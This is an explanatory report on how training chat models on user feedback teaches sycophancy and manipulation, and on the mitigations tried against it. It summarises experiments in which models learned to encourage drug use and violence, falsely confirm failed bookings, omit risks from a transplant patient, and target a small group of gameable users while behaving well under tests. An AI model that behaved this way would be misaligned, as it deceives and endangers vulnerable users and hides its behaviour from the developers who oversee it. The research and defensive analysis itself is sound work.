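# Mitigations for engagement-seeking behaviour in models trained on user feedback, and their limits

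## How training on user feedback teaches a model to seek engagement

Engagement-seeking behaviour in a language model is behaviour the model has learned because it wins approval or continued use, whether or not it serves the user. It ranges from praising a weak essay to telling someone with an addiction that one more dose is a good idea. The mild end is mostly sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests justify. The serious end is manipulation, which means influencing a user's beliefs, choices or ratings through deception, omission or exploiting a weakness.

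A model can learn to seek engagement without bad intent on anyone's part. When a company trains its chat model on user feedback, some users reward flattery or false reassurance, and training makes the model produce more of both. A developer who wants to use this feedback therefore needs defences, and judging those defences requires understanding how the model learns the behaviour.

### The training loop

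A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it to give useful replies. For this they have mostly relied on annotator preferences, which they collect by paying people to compare or rate replies, usually in conversations that are not the annotators' own. User feedback comes from the people who use the product. It can be explicit, like a thumbs up or a heart, or implicit, like continuing the conversation or coming back the next day.

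Training on user feedback runs in a loop:

1. People talk to the current version of the model, and the company records the conversations.
2. Some of these people leave a signal. Most replies get none.
3. The company turns the signals into a training target. It can train a reward model, a second model that predicts feedback and so can score replies that nobody rated. Or it can use the labels directly, treating approved replies as good examples and disapproved ones as bad.
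4. An optimisation step changes the chat model so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more probable and replies like the low-scoring ones less so.
5. The updated model goes out to users, and the next round begins with the conversations it produces.

The last step makes small differences compound. A model that has drifted slightly towards flattery produces more flattering replies, so the next round of training has more of them to reward.

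Companies have good reasons to train models on user feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) give three in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*: the data cost nothing, satisfied users use the product more, and feedback from individuals allows a model to adapt to each of them. Some companies already train models this way. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), by Meta's generative-AI group, describes a reward model that predicts how likely a reply is to receive a "Love" reaction. Meta trained a chat model on that prediction together with separate objectives for helpfulness and safety. In live tests that compared versions on real users, Love reactions rose by 28%. This shows that the training produces more of the reaction it rewards, but a count of Love reactions can't show whether the conversations did people more good.

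### Approval and benefit

The trouble starts where approval and benefit come apart. Feedback gaming is obtaining positive feedback by means that do not benefit the user who gives it, and a gameable user is one whom a model can lead to give positive feedback by harmful means. Williams and colleagues offer several reasons to expect that such users exist:

- People tend to approve of replies that confirm what they already think.
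- The rating comes at once, while the cost of bad advice may take weeks to show.
- Users do not see everything a model does. If it uses a tool in the background and the tool fails, they have only the model's word for what happened.
- A few users may want to teach the model harmful conduct, and rate it accordingly.

The third reason applies to everyone, because even sensible people cannot rate what they cannot see. The first reason varies greatly from person to person.

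Part of the problem may also lie in the reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of how developers improved chat models version by version in live use, lists biases that made models of user signals unfit as a direct training target. Some are prediction errors that better modelling might fix. The share of positive ratings differs between, say, romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can score well by recognising the kind of conversation instead of the quality of the reply. It can also rely on the user's mood in earlier turns. Other biases are in the labels themselves. Users often skip the thumbs up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, and they tend to give it at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common. A reward model that predicted such feedback perfectly would still favour long answers over useful questions,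 and would favour warm farewells most.

Annotators are fallible too, so feedback gaming is not confined to user feedback. Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent study by Wen and others in which training on annotators' judgements led models to mislead real human evaluators. There is one important difference. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so the only tricks that pay are those that work on annotators in general. With a user it has the conversation so far, and perhaps a stored memory of earlier ones, and it can fit the trick to the person. (The exception is an annotator who chats with the model while rating it, and who gives away information in the same manner as a user.)

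### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues ran a small-scale version of training on user feedback to see what a model would learn from it. They started mainly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta released in 2024 and had already safety-trained. They placed it in four settings.

- *Therapy-like talk.* The user describes a problem such as gambling, drug use or violence, and is drawn to carrying on with it.
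- *Failed bookings.* The user asks for a flight, hotel, table or ticket. The model calls a booking tool, which returns an error. The user sees neither the call nor the error.
- *Advice on risky acts.* The user is undecided about doing something harmful, such as skipping a medicine. A further model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead after reading the reply. Users who do so have a good experience at first, which can raise their later ratings.
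- *Political questions.* The user asks for the model's opinion in words that give away their own.

Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these settings, enough that no training run had to repeat one. Conversations included only one or two replies from the model being trained.

No humans took part. A language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. In three settings this was Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself. In the risky-acts setting it was GPT-4o-mini, because Llama's ratings there were not realistic enough. The researchers did not take a single number from the rater but the probability it gave to every rating, and computed the average

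r = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 10·p(10).

A rater split evenly between 6 and 8 gives a reward of 7. For conversations with several turns, the researchers averaged the reward across turns. They then ranked the conversations by reward, labelled the top sixteenth thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs down, and discarded the rest. Most runs sampled 160 openings per environment in each round, which left ten thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down examples.

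The researchers trained the model on these examples with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which uses single replies labelled good or bad. KTO raises the probability of the good replies and lowers that of the bad ones. The more familiar preference methods need a comparison between two replies to the same prompt, which users seldom provide. The updated model then held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

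In the first version of the experiment, every user was gameable. The starting model behaved well apart from some lapses in the risky-acts setting, and it could discover other behaviour only through random variation in its replies. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on.

| Setting | Mean rating before | Mean rating after | What the model learned |
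|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | 4.3 | 8.6 | To encourage drug use, theft or violence, and sometimes to advise on how to go about it |
| Failed bookings | 2.9 | 8.3 | To claim success, cast doubt on the plan, or carry on as if no error had occurred |
| Advice on risky acts | 8.4 | 9.5 | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | 6.8 | 9.6 | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

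In one booking conversation, the restaurant's system was down and the tool returned a message warning against giving false information. The trained model still congratulated the couple on their anniversary and confirmed a table for Friday at 7:30. In the risky-acts setting, it told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an immunosuppressant would probably make little difference.

A developer who watched only the ratings would have counted all four runs as successes. Williams and colleagues examined the highest-rated version from each run because a company would choose that one to release. The ratings also don't track the harm. They rose least in the risky-acts setting, where they started high, but training in that setting still increased the share of simulated users who went on to do the harmful act.

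The list of biases in *CharacterFlywheel* leaves open whether a model games errors in the reward model or approval itself. This design used the simulated users' own scores to select training examples, with no separate reward model that could mispredict them. The model was therefore gaming approval, and a more accurate predictor of approval would not have helped.

Several checks suggest that the result does not depend on one training method or one model. Expert Iteration, which trains only on the best conversations, gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful, with less tuning of the training settings. What a model learned in one setting sometimes carried over to another. After training on risky acts alone, Llama's rating in the booking setting rose from 2.9 to 7.7 because it had also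 started lying about bookings. In contrast, the booking rating of the model trained on political questions fell slightly. Training on longer conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not markedly increase harm. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a weak optimiser and expect better ones to make manipulation more effective. That is plausible, but their runs could not show it.

"Seeking" engagement here describes the behaviour that training selected, which doesn't require the model to want anything. The researchers asked one trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied, using a prompt that pressed it hard for its motives. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and only rarely wrote of exploiting a weakness. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model actually arrives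 at its reply.

### When only 2% of users are gameable

Making every simulated user gameable is defensible for the failed bookings, where no user can see the error, but not for therapy-like talk, where many people would think better of a reply that told them a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore split the simulated users in the therapy-like setting into two groups and gave each user a short stored memory. The gameable users had memories that mentioned traits such as dependence on the chatbot's advice, and they approved of validation. The other users had memories that suggested independence, and they approved of replies that were kind but set limits.

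When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and give them harmful replies, while behaving properly with the other 98%. The researchers wrote two nearly identical cases to illustrate this. In both, a restaurant owner called Mateo wanted help with his anger after shouting at his sous-chef and snapping at his wife. When the memory described him as open to feedback, the model suggested looking for the causes of his stress. When it described him as believing the chatbot was infallible, the model told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should yell at them more often.

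An invented example shows why so small a group is enough. Suppose that feedback runs from 0 to 1, and that users respond to candid and to validating replies like this:

| | Ordinary users (98%) | Gameable users (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Validating reply | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A model that is candid with everyone receives an average reward of 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790. One that validates everyone receives 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.214, a drop any company would notice. The best available policy is to be candid with ordinary users and validate only the gameable ones, which yields 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802. This is only 0.012 more than candour with everyone, a difference that would be hard to tell from noise on a chart of average satisfaction. But training acts on individual conversations, and validation triples the reward in those with gameable users, from 0.3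 to 0.9. If the gameable group were smaller, the average gain would be smaller but still positive.

Selecting training examples from the extremes of the ratings can strengthen the effect. If the developer in this example ranks all conversations together and keeps the top sixteenth (6.25%), that set includes every validated gameable user, because their score of 0.9 is the highest anyone gives. Gameable users make up 2% of all users but would supply almost a third of the positive examples.

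The measured ratings follow a similar pattern. After training with 2% gameable users, the mean rating from gameable users rose from 4.3 to 6.5, and the mean rating from ordinary users rose from 6.8 to 7.1. Weighted by population share, the average rose by about 0.39 points, of which gameable users contributed only 0.04. Most of the rise a developer would see on the chart is therefore a real gain in ordinary users' approval, combined with a small gain from manipulation. By contrast, when the model was trained on gameable users alone, its rating from ordinary users fell to 1.4.

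All of this depends on the model recognising which users are gameable. In the invented example, validation raises the expected reward only when the chance that a user is gameable exceeds one half, because a right guess gains 0.6 and a wrong one loses 0.6. Williams and colleagues tested weaker cues, with half of the users gameable. When the cue was an arbitrary marker in the memory, with gameable users liking red and the others blue, the model learned the harmful pattern faster than it had from signs of gullibility. With no memory and only subtle cues, or none, in the opening message, it had to rely on the user's later replies and made more mistakes. About 75% of its conversations with gameable users were then harmful, as were 20% of those with ordinary users. If only 2% of users were gameable, the reward lost through such mistakes would be about thirteen times the reward gained from manipulation,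 at least on the invented numbers. Training would then push the model back towards candour until it found a better cue.

### How far the result carries

The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the rules for when they gave approval. The gameable users rewarded only validation of harmful plans, and did so more consistently than any real person would. The booking tool always failed, and the risky acts always turned out pleasant in the short run. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of how common gameable users are or how often a deployed model would manipulate them. It does support the claim that if some users reward harmful replies and a model can recognise them, this kind of training can teach the model to find and exploit them. Williams and colleagues say much the same, and add that a trial with real users would have been costly and ethically doubtful.

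The models are also small, and old by the standards of late 2026. It is uncertain whether a current model would learn the same behaviour as quickly. The incentive comes from the feedback, so a more capable model faces it too, and is probably better at reading its users. But a model with stronger safety training might validate dangerous plans so rarely that training would have nothing to reinforce. Companies may also combine user feedback with other objectives, as Meta did, whereas the experiment used only user ratings.

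Evidence from real users is milder but points the same way. The end-of-conversation flattery in *CharacterFlywheel* and the sycophancy of OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update both appeared in live products. Williams and colleagues also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This is suggestive at most, because a handful of cases cannot show whether the cause was the training or something else about the platforms or their users.

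### Removed, displaced or hidden

A defence that suppresses one harmful behaviour leaves the incentive for it in place as long as some users still reward the model for misleading them. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on these experiments, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because when the developer detects and removes one form of manipulation, another appears that is a little harder to see.

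If the booking assistant's developer discovers the false confirmations and acts against them, the defence may *remove* the behaviour, so that the model reports the error and doesn't replace the lie with another trick. It may instead *displace* the behaviour, so that the model stops inventing reservations but talks the user out of going, and the failed booking never comes up. Williams and colleagues saw this happen when they used a veto model, a language model that screens harmful conversations out of the training data. The defence may also leave the behaviour *hidden*, if the model still lies to users whose stored memory marks them as trusting, but the developer's tests include no such users. A displaced behaviour can also be hidden if nobody tests for it. In all these cases, the developer's tests would show fewer false confirmations.

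## Choosing what to ask users and when

The surest way to keep a model from gaming its users' feedback is not to train on that feedback. But developers then lose data that is cheap to collect, personal, and current enough to reflect what people are asking about this week.

As a middle course, a developer can collect user feedback only to detect problems, such as a sudden drop in ratings on tax questions, and train on something else. This removes most of the pressure on the model, but a company that tests several versions and releases the best-rated one is still selecting for ratings, though more slowly.

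A developer who wants to train on user feedback can choose among several signals, which differ mainly in how much users know when they give them.

| Signal | What it measures | How a model can win it without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | Whether the user liked the reply on reading it | Flattery, false confidence, leaving out bad news |
| Continued conversation | Whether the user sent another message | Incomplete answers, teasers, keeping a worry alive |
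| Return visits | Whether the user expects another visit to be worthwhile, or has formed a habit | Validation, encouraging dependence |
| Considered judgement | What the user, on reflection, wants more of | Confirming opinions that the user also holds on reflection |
| Rating after the outcome | How things turned out, as far as the user can tell | Steering the user towards choices whose costs come late or stay out of sight |

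### Ratings given on the spot

Williams and colleagues decided which of their simulated users would reward harmful replies. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested real people, mostly on advice about personal conflicts.

The researchers first measured how often chat models take the user's side. They gave 11,587 prompts, drawn from three sources, to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. A language model then sorted the replies, and the researchers calculated what share of those that took a clear position endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

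- *Requests for advice* (3,027). The models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than human respondents, who did so in 39% of cases.
- *Posts from a Reddit forum* (2,000). People describe a conflict there and others vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers took only posts where the vote had gone against the poster, so the human rate of endorsement was zero by construction. The models endorsed the poster in 51% of cases.
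- *Statements about harmful acts* (6,560), such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% of them.

Overall, the researchers found that the models' endorsement rate was 49% higher than the human rate. The models were from the GPT-4o generation, and later models may have different rates. The experiments with people are less likely to become outdated, because they concern how people respond to endorsement from any model.

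The three experiments had 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum in which voters had blamed the poster. They then read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or agreed with the voters. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a live model, which the researchers had set to either endorse or disapprove of the participant's conduct.

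Participants who received endorsement were more convinced that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the two studies of imagined dilemmas and by 25% in the live conversations. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest. Yet those who received endorsement rated the replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and trusted the model more. In the live conversations and one of the imagined studies, they were also 13% more inclined to use it again.

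If a company compared these two chatbots on live users, the endorsing one would get higher ratings and more trust, and probably more return visits. The company's data would not show that its users had become less willing to reconcile. If the company then trained on the ratings, it would reward the model for making this worse.

The effect was also robust. Replies in a neutral, machine-like tone shifted people's judgements about as much as warm ones. Participants who believed that an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but it influenced them just as much. The effect persisted when the researchers controlled for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, so it did not depend on one vulnerable group. Mild flattery would therefore earn high ratings from almost anyone, and a model trained on those ratings would not have to pick out a susceptible 2%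 of users, as in the simulations.

The replies either endorsed or disapproved, with no neutral version for comparison because people tended to read neutral replies as endorsement, so some of the difference in ratings may come from dislike of being told off. The inclination to return was only a stated intention after a single exchange. In the live conversations nobody established who was at fault, so some participants who saw no need to apologise may have been right. This is less likely in the imagined dilemmas, where voters had blamed the poster. For advice about conflicts, then, a high rating is poor evidence of benefit. It is probably better evidence where users can check the result before they rate it, for example by running a spreadsheet formula.

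### Continued conversation and return visits

A company could judge a reply by what users do next, rather than by what they think of it. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos in a social media feed, have long worked this way. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why this can fail even when a company cares only about its users' welfare. In its example, a party guest empties a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping that someone would take it away. The host's conclusion would have been sound if the bowl had held salad.

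Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and counts only the second self's preferences as what the person really wants. The user sees a stream of items. Each has an average value *v* to the forward-looking self, whose interest survives each item with probability *q*. The time an item takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this probability "moreishness". The expected session length *T* and the expected benefit *S* are then

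T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each line, the first term covers the part of the session that the user wants, and the second covers the part where the user is done but can't stop. A user who expects *S* to be negative stays away, so *T* falls to zero.

Some invented numbers make the difficulty plain. Let *W* be 1 and *v* be 1.4.

| Content | q | p | Session length | Benefit to user |
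|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 items | 2.0 |
| Holds interest longer | 0.86 | 0 | 7 items | 2.8 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 items | 0 |

The company can observe session length but not benefit, so it can't tell the two changes apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises session length leaves the user with no benefit. If that content were any more moreish, the user would quit altogether.

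They don't conclude that engagement is always a bad guide, because content that is hard to put down may also be more valuable. If, in the same example, *v* rises by 0.8 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, the benefit peaks at 3 when sessions reach six items and falls to zero at about ten. Up to that peak, a company that maximised session length would benefit its users, but it could not tell from session length alone where the peak was.

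Applying this to a chatbot takes some guesswork. Typing another message is more deliberate than scrolling, which should make *p* lower, but a reply that ends with a tempting offer to reveal more might raise it. Conversation length is also ambiguous, because people keep typing when the first answer was no good.

Return visits look like a better signal, because in this model the forward-looking self decides whether to visit, but they indicate only that the user expects visiting to be better than staying away. The user in the last row of the table gets nothing from the platform and is only just on the point of quitting. Designers of recommender systems have tried to infer lasting value from return visits. Doing so also assumes that users estimate their own benefit accurately and that use doesn't change their later needs. Validation that makes people trust an AI model more undermines the first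 assumption, and dependence undermines the second. Training on returns also rewards the model for influence that takes days to have an effect, which conflicts with defences that shorten its planning horizon. A person whose problem the model has solved may also have no reason to come back.

### Considered judgements

A company can ask people what they want instead of inferring it from their behaviour. Economists call the preferences people report *stated preferences* and those inferred from their choices *revealed preferences*.

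*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the posts Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for users with what those users said they wanted to see. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users and collected two sets of posts for each. One set held the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown the user, based on predicted engagement such as replies, reposts and lingering on a post. The other held the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about every post, in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

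Users preferred the posts chosen by Twitter's algorithm to recent posts only slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political posts, they valued the algorithm's choices less than the recent ones, by 0.18. The algorithm's selection also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

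The researchers next simulated a feed built on stated preferences, keeping the ten posts each person most wanted out of the roughly twenty they had judged. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping posts by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same.

This suggests that asking people to reflect doesn't remove the preference for agreement that sycophancy exploits. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the endorsing model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they might also have favoured it if asked a more searching question than "did you like this?" Asking for a considered judgement can filter out content that people consume and regret, but it does less to filter out misleading content that they approve of.

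Combining stated preferences with a second criterion may help. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted posts in favour of the less hostile one, hostility towards opponents fell sharply without the feed becoming more one-sided. Chatbot developers could similarly ask users which replies they want and use a separate standard, such as accuracy, to choose between those they want equally.

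This evidence is limited because the simulated feed drew on only about twenty posts per person, around half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. People might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if there had been more of them. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally. Surveys are also hard to use in practice because few people answer them. Engagement data are so much more plentiful that they still dominate ranking on real platforms.

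### Ratings after the outcome

A user can judge advice better after acting on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method based on this idea, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The method simulates the consequences of advice because waiting for real ones would be slow and exposing people to harmful ones would be unethical.

The main test involved a shopping assistant. Three products, such as televisions, each had a price and eight features. The chatbot had access to the full list, but the customer, who had a requirement such as 8K resolution, had to ask the chatbot.

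1. A simulated customer, which a larger language model plays, asks the chatbot about the products.
2. The customer picks one of them or decides not to buy.
3. A *world model*, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, simulates the outcome. The customer might discover that the new television doesn't have 8K.
4. The customer, now knowing the outcome, compares two such interactions and chooses the better one.
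5. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons.

For comparison, they trained other copies of the chatbot on judgements that the customer made without seeing the outcome.

The method works because a rating on the spot is partly a forecast. If *U*(*s*) is the customer's eventual benefit when the true state of the world is *s*, the rating reflects the average of *U* over the states that the customer *believes* in:

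foresight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from the customer's beliefs.

The chatbot influences those beliefs, so it can raise the rating by making the customer too hopeful. In hindsight training the average runs over the world model's predictions:

hindsight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from the world model.

If the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt, the chatbot's claims about a television can't change whether the simulated television has 8K. The world model may be wrong, but the chatbot gains nothing by lying about the television.

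Liang and colleagues also work out how much a limited period of hindsight can miss. If the customer observes *N* steps, each later step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, and the rewards at each step span a range *R*, then the estimated difference between two ways of advising is off by at most γ^(N+1) · R/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and *R* = 1, the possible error is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how long the developer is willing to wait before asking for feedback.

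The researchers scored the customer's true benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable option. With Llama-2-7B as the chatbot, training on immediate judgements produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true benefit of −0.71, because most customers bought a product that failed the requirement. Hindsight training lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised true benefit to 0.18. Using the chatbot's own, weaker world model still raised true benefit to 0.12.

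They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers could return the product) | 64% | 23% |

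The first row is the striking one. A company that collected only immediate ratings could hardly have told these chatbots apart.

The setting suited the method, though, because a simulator can look up whether a television has 8K and a buyer can recognise it. Neither is possible for a question such as how a sister will take an apology. The participants also chose questions from a short menu and read replies that the researchers had generated beforehand. The benefits carried over unevenly to other tasks. On a test of how far replies shift with a user's stated preferences, where lower is better, hindsight training lowered the score only from 0.685 to 0.667.

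Feedback given in hindsight would also miss some harms. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so they would have no reason to complain about a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase. The booking assistant that hides a failed reservation by persuading the user to stay at home could go unnoticed for the same reason. A developer who simulates outcomes could show the rater what the user missed, and the researchers did test a version with full information about outcomes, but real users seldom have that information.

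A model may also change the standard by which the user judges, but the theory treats the user's preferences as fixed and corrects only their predictions. If a chatbot has convinced someone that they were blameless, they may still rate its advice highly after losing a friend. The rater sees the original conversation as well as the outcome, so persuasive wording can still influence the rating.

Delaying the question can also reward bad advice. In Williams and colleagues' risky-acts setting, skipping a medicine felt fine at first, so asking users a day later would have rewarded the advice to skip it, perhaps more convincingly than an immediate rating.

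A company whose product is already in use could skip the simulation and ask real users a week later how things went. It would get fewer answers, and would have to work out which of the model's many replies led to the outcome. This still seems clearly better than asking immediately for purchases, bookings and code, where the result arrives soon and the user can recognise it. For advice on health or relationships, a developer needs some judgement besides the user's own.

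### Company commitments and legal limits

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. After withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, the company changed how it uses feedback and began working on measures of long-term usefulness. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

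The same statement describes daily, weekly or monthly return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. This is its weak point, because endorsement made people more inclined to return but less willing to make amends. OpenAI also doesn't specify which measures it trains on and which it only monitors. Meta's published work on predicted "Love" reactions is more explicit, and immediate approval is one of its training targets.

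Neither company's account binds it to anything, but some rules now in force concern engagement. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026) jointly with four other agencies, and they took effect on 15 July 2026. Under Article 2, they apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), lists anti-addiction measures and stronger protection for minors and elderly users among the requirements. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks digital regulation, summarises Article 19 as requiring providers to offer convenient ways to leave.

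Providers of companion apps in China therefore have a legal reason to care whether users can stop using them. The rules don't cover a customer-service bot that offers no continuing emotional interaction, no matter how much it flatters users. A convenient exit also changes the product but not the training reward, so a provider could offer one and still train on conversation length. The anti-addiction requirement might apply to training if regulators treat a habit-forming training target as part of the service's design.

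California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which covers companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to an AI, take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material, and by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The bill also requires operators to publish details of their protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A company could do all of this and still train its model on thumbs up or return visits. The break reminder would come too late to prevent the change that Cheng and colleagues measured in live conversations of eight turns.

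## Weighing user feedback against annotator preferences

Companies seldom train on user feedback of any kind alone. Most developers already have a reward built from annotator preferences, and the obvious defence is to add user feedback to it with a small weight, so that annotators' dislike of flattery counts for more than users' fondness for it. How well this works depends on the weight, on which conversations the annotators judge, and on whether annotators actually dislike flattery.

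### How the weight determines whom the model flatters

Let *A* be the score a reply would get from annotators and *U* the score it would get from the user, both between 0 and 1. A developer who gives user feedback the weight *w* trains the model on

R = (1 − w)·A + w·U.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores look like this. Ordinary users now prefer flattery too, only less strongly than gameable ones.

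| | Annotators | Ordinary users | Gameable users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Flattering reply | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Write *a* for the margin by which annotators prefer candour and *u* for the margin by which a user prefers flattery. Flattery earns more than candour when *wu* exceeds (1 − *w*)*a*, which means when

w > a/(a + u).

Here *a* is 0.2. For ordinary users *u* is 0.4, so flattery earns the higher reward when the weight on user feedback is above 1/3. For gameable users *u* is 0.8, and the threshold falls to 1/5. The mixed rewards at three weights illustrate both sides of these thresholds.

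| Weight on user feedback | Ordinary user: candid / flattering | Gameable user: candid / flattering | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.68 / 0.54 | 0.65 / 0.55 | Candour with everyone |
| 0.25 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.575 / 0.625 | Flattery of gameable users only |
| 0.40 | 0.62 / 0.66 | 0.50 / 0.70 | Flattery of everyone |

If a developer saw flattery everywhere with the weight on user feedback at 0.4 and cut it to 0.25, the flattery would disappear from almost every conversation. The developer might naturally conclude that the cut had worked.

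Real training stops well before the better-paid reply has driven out the other one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far behaviour shifts along the way. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training on annotator preferences through a reward model.) In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(β*r*), where *r* is the reply's reward and β the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If all flattering replies earn one reward and all candid replies another, it follows that

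odds of flattery after training = odds before × exp(β · (R of flattery − R of candour)).

Take the weight of 0.25, a model that flatters everyone 10% of the time before training, and a β of 60. The reward gap is 0.05 in favour of flattery for gameable users and 0.05 against it for ordinary ones. After training, the model flatters gameable users 69% of the time and ordinary users 0.6% of the time. If gameable users make up 2% of the total, the overall rate of flattery has dropped from 10% to about 2%. A chart of average sycophancy would show a large improvement while the users most at risk were getting seven times as much of it as before. (This assumes, as earlier, that the model can tell the two groups apart.)

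In this example, a low enough weight on user feedback protects every user. Since *U* runs from 0 to 1, no user can prefer flattery by more than 1, so candour scores higher than flattery at any weight below *a*/(*a* + 1). With *a* at 0.2, that ceiling is 1/6. User feedback could still help choose between replies that annotators rate about equally, which may be all that a careful developer wants from it.

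The guarantee depends on two conditions that are hard to meet. First, the developer must know the scale of the user scores. A reward model may spread its scores more widely than the developer realises, and if the user scores had twice the assumed spread, the threshold for ordinary users would fall from 1/3 to 1/5 with *w* unchanged. Second, annotators must prefer candour by at least *a* in every conversation, including the ones where users most want to hear something else.

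### Mixing in safety data

Williams and colleagues tested a version of this defence on their simulated users. They used two public datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one labelled as better for helpfulness or safety. To fit their training method, they split each pair into a good example and a bad example, then added these to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down conversations in every round. They hoped that regular examples of safe behaviour would keep the model from ever trying the most harmful replies.

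Mixing safety data with the user feedback made little difference. Even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples, the model learned almost as much harmful behaviour as before. PKU-SafeRLHF did not help much more than HH-RLHF. The mixing did improve the model's scores on public safety benchmarks, which made the problem harder to notice.

This result is evidence against only one way of using annotator preferences as a counterweight. In the formula above, *A* and *U* are scores for the same reply, but in this experiment they were scores for different replies in different conversations. The simulated users rated replies to the gambler, while the annotators' examples covered other people's questions, so no annotator told the model that encouraging a gambler was wrong. A model can satisfy both groups by behaving well on the sort of prompt found in safety collections and badly with users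 who reward bad behaviour. The stored memory in front of each therapy-like conversation makes the two easy to distinguish. The experimenters don't offer this explanation, but it fits their finding that the harm was specific to context.

A second reason to expect little from such data is that the starting model had already been through safety training, and training on user feedback overcame that within a few rounds. More of the same safety training on similar prompts was likely to be a weak obstacle.

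A developer who relies on annotators should therefore have them judge conversations from the product, with the user's memory and background visible. This is slower and raises privacy problems, but without that context, nothing in the annotator preferences (*A*) counteracts user feedback (*U*) in the cases that matter.

### "Love" reactions against helpfulness and safety

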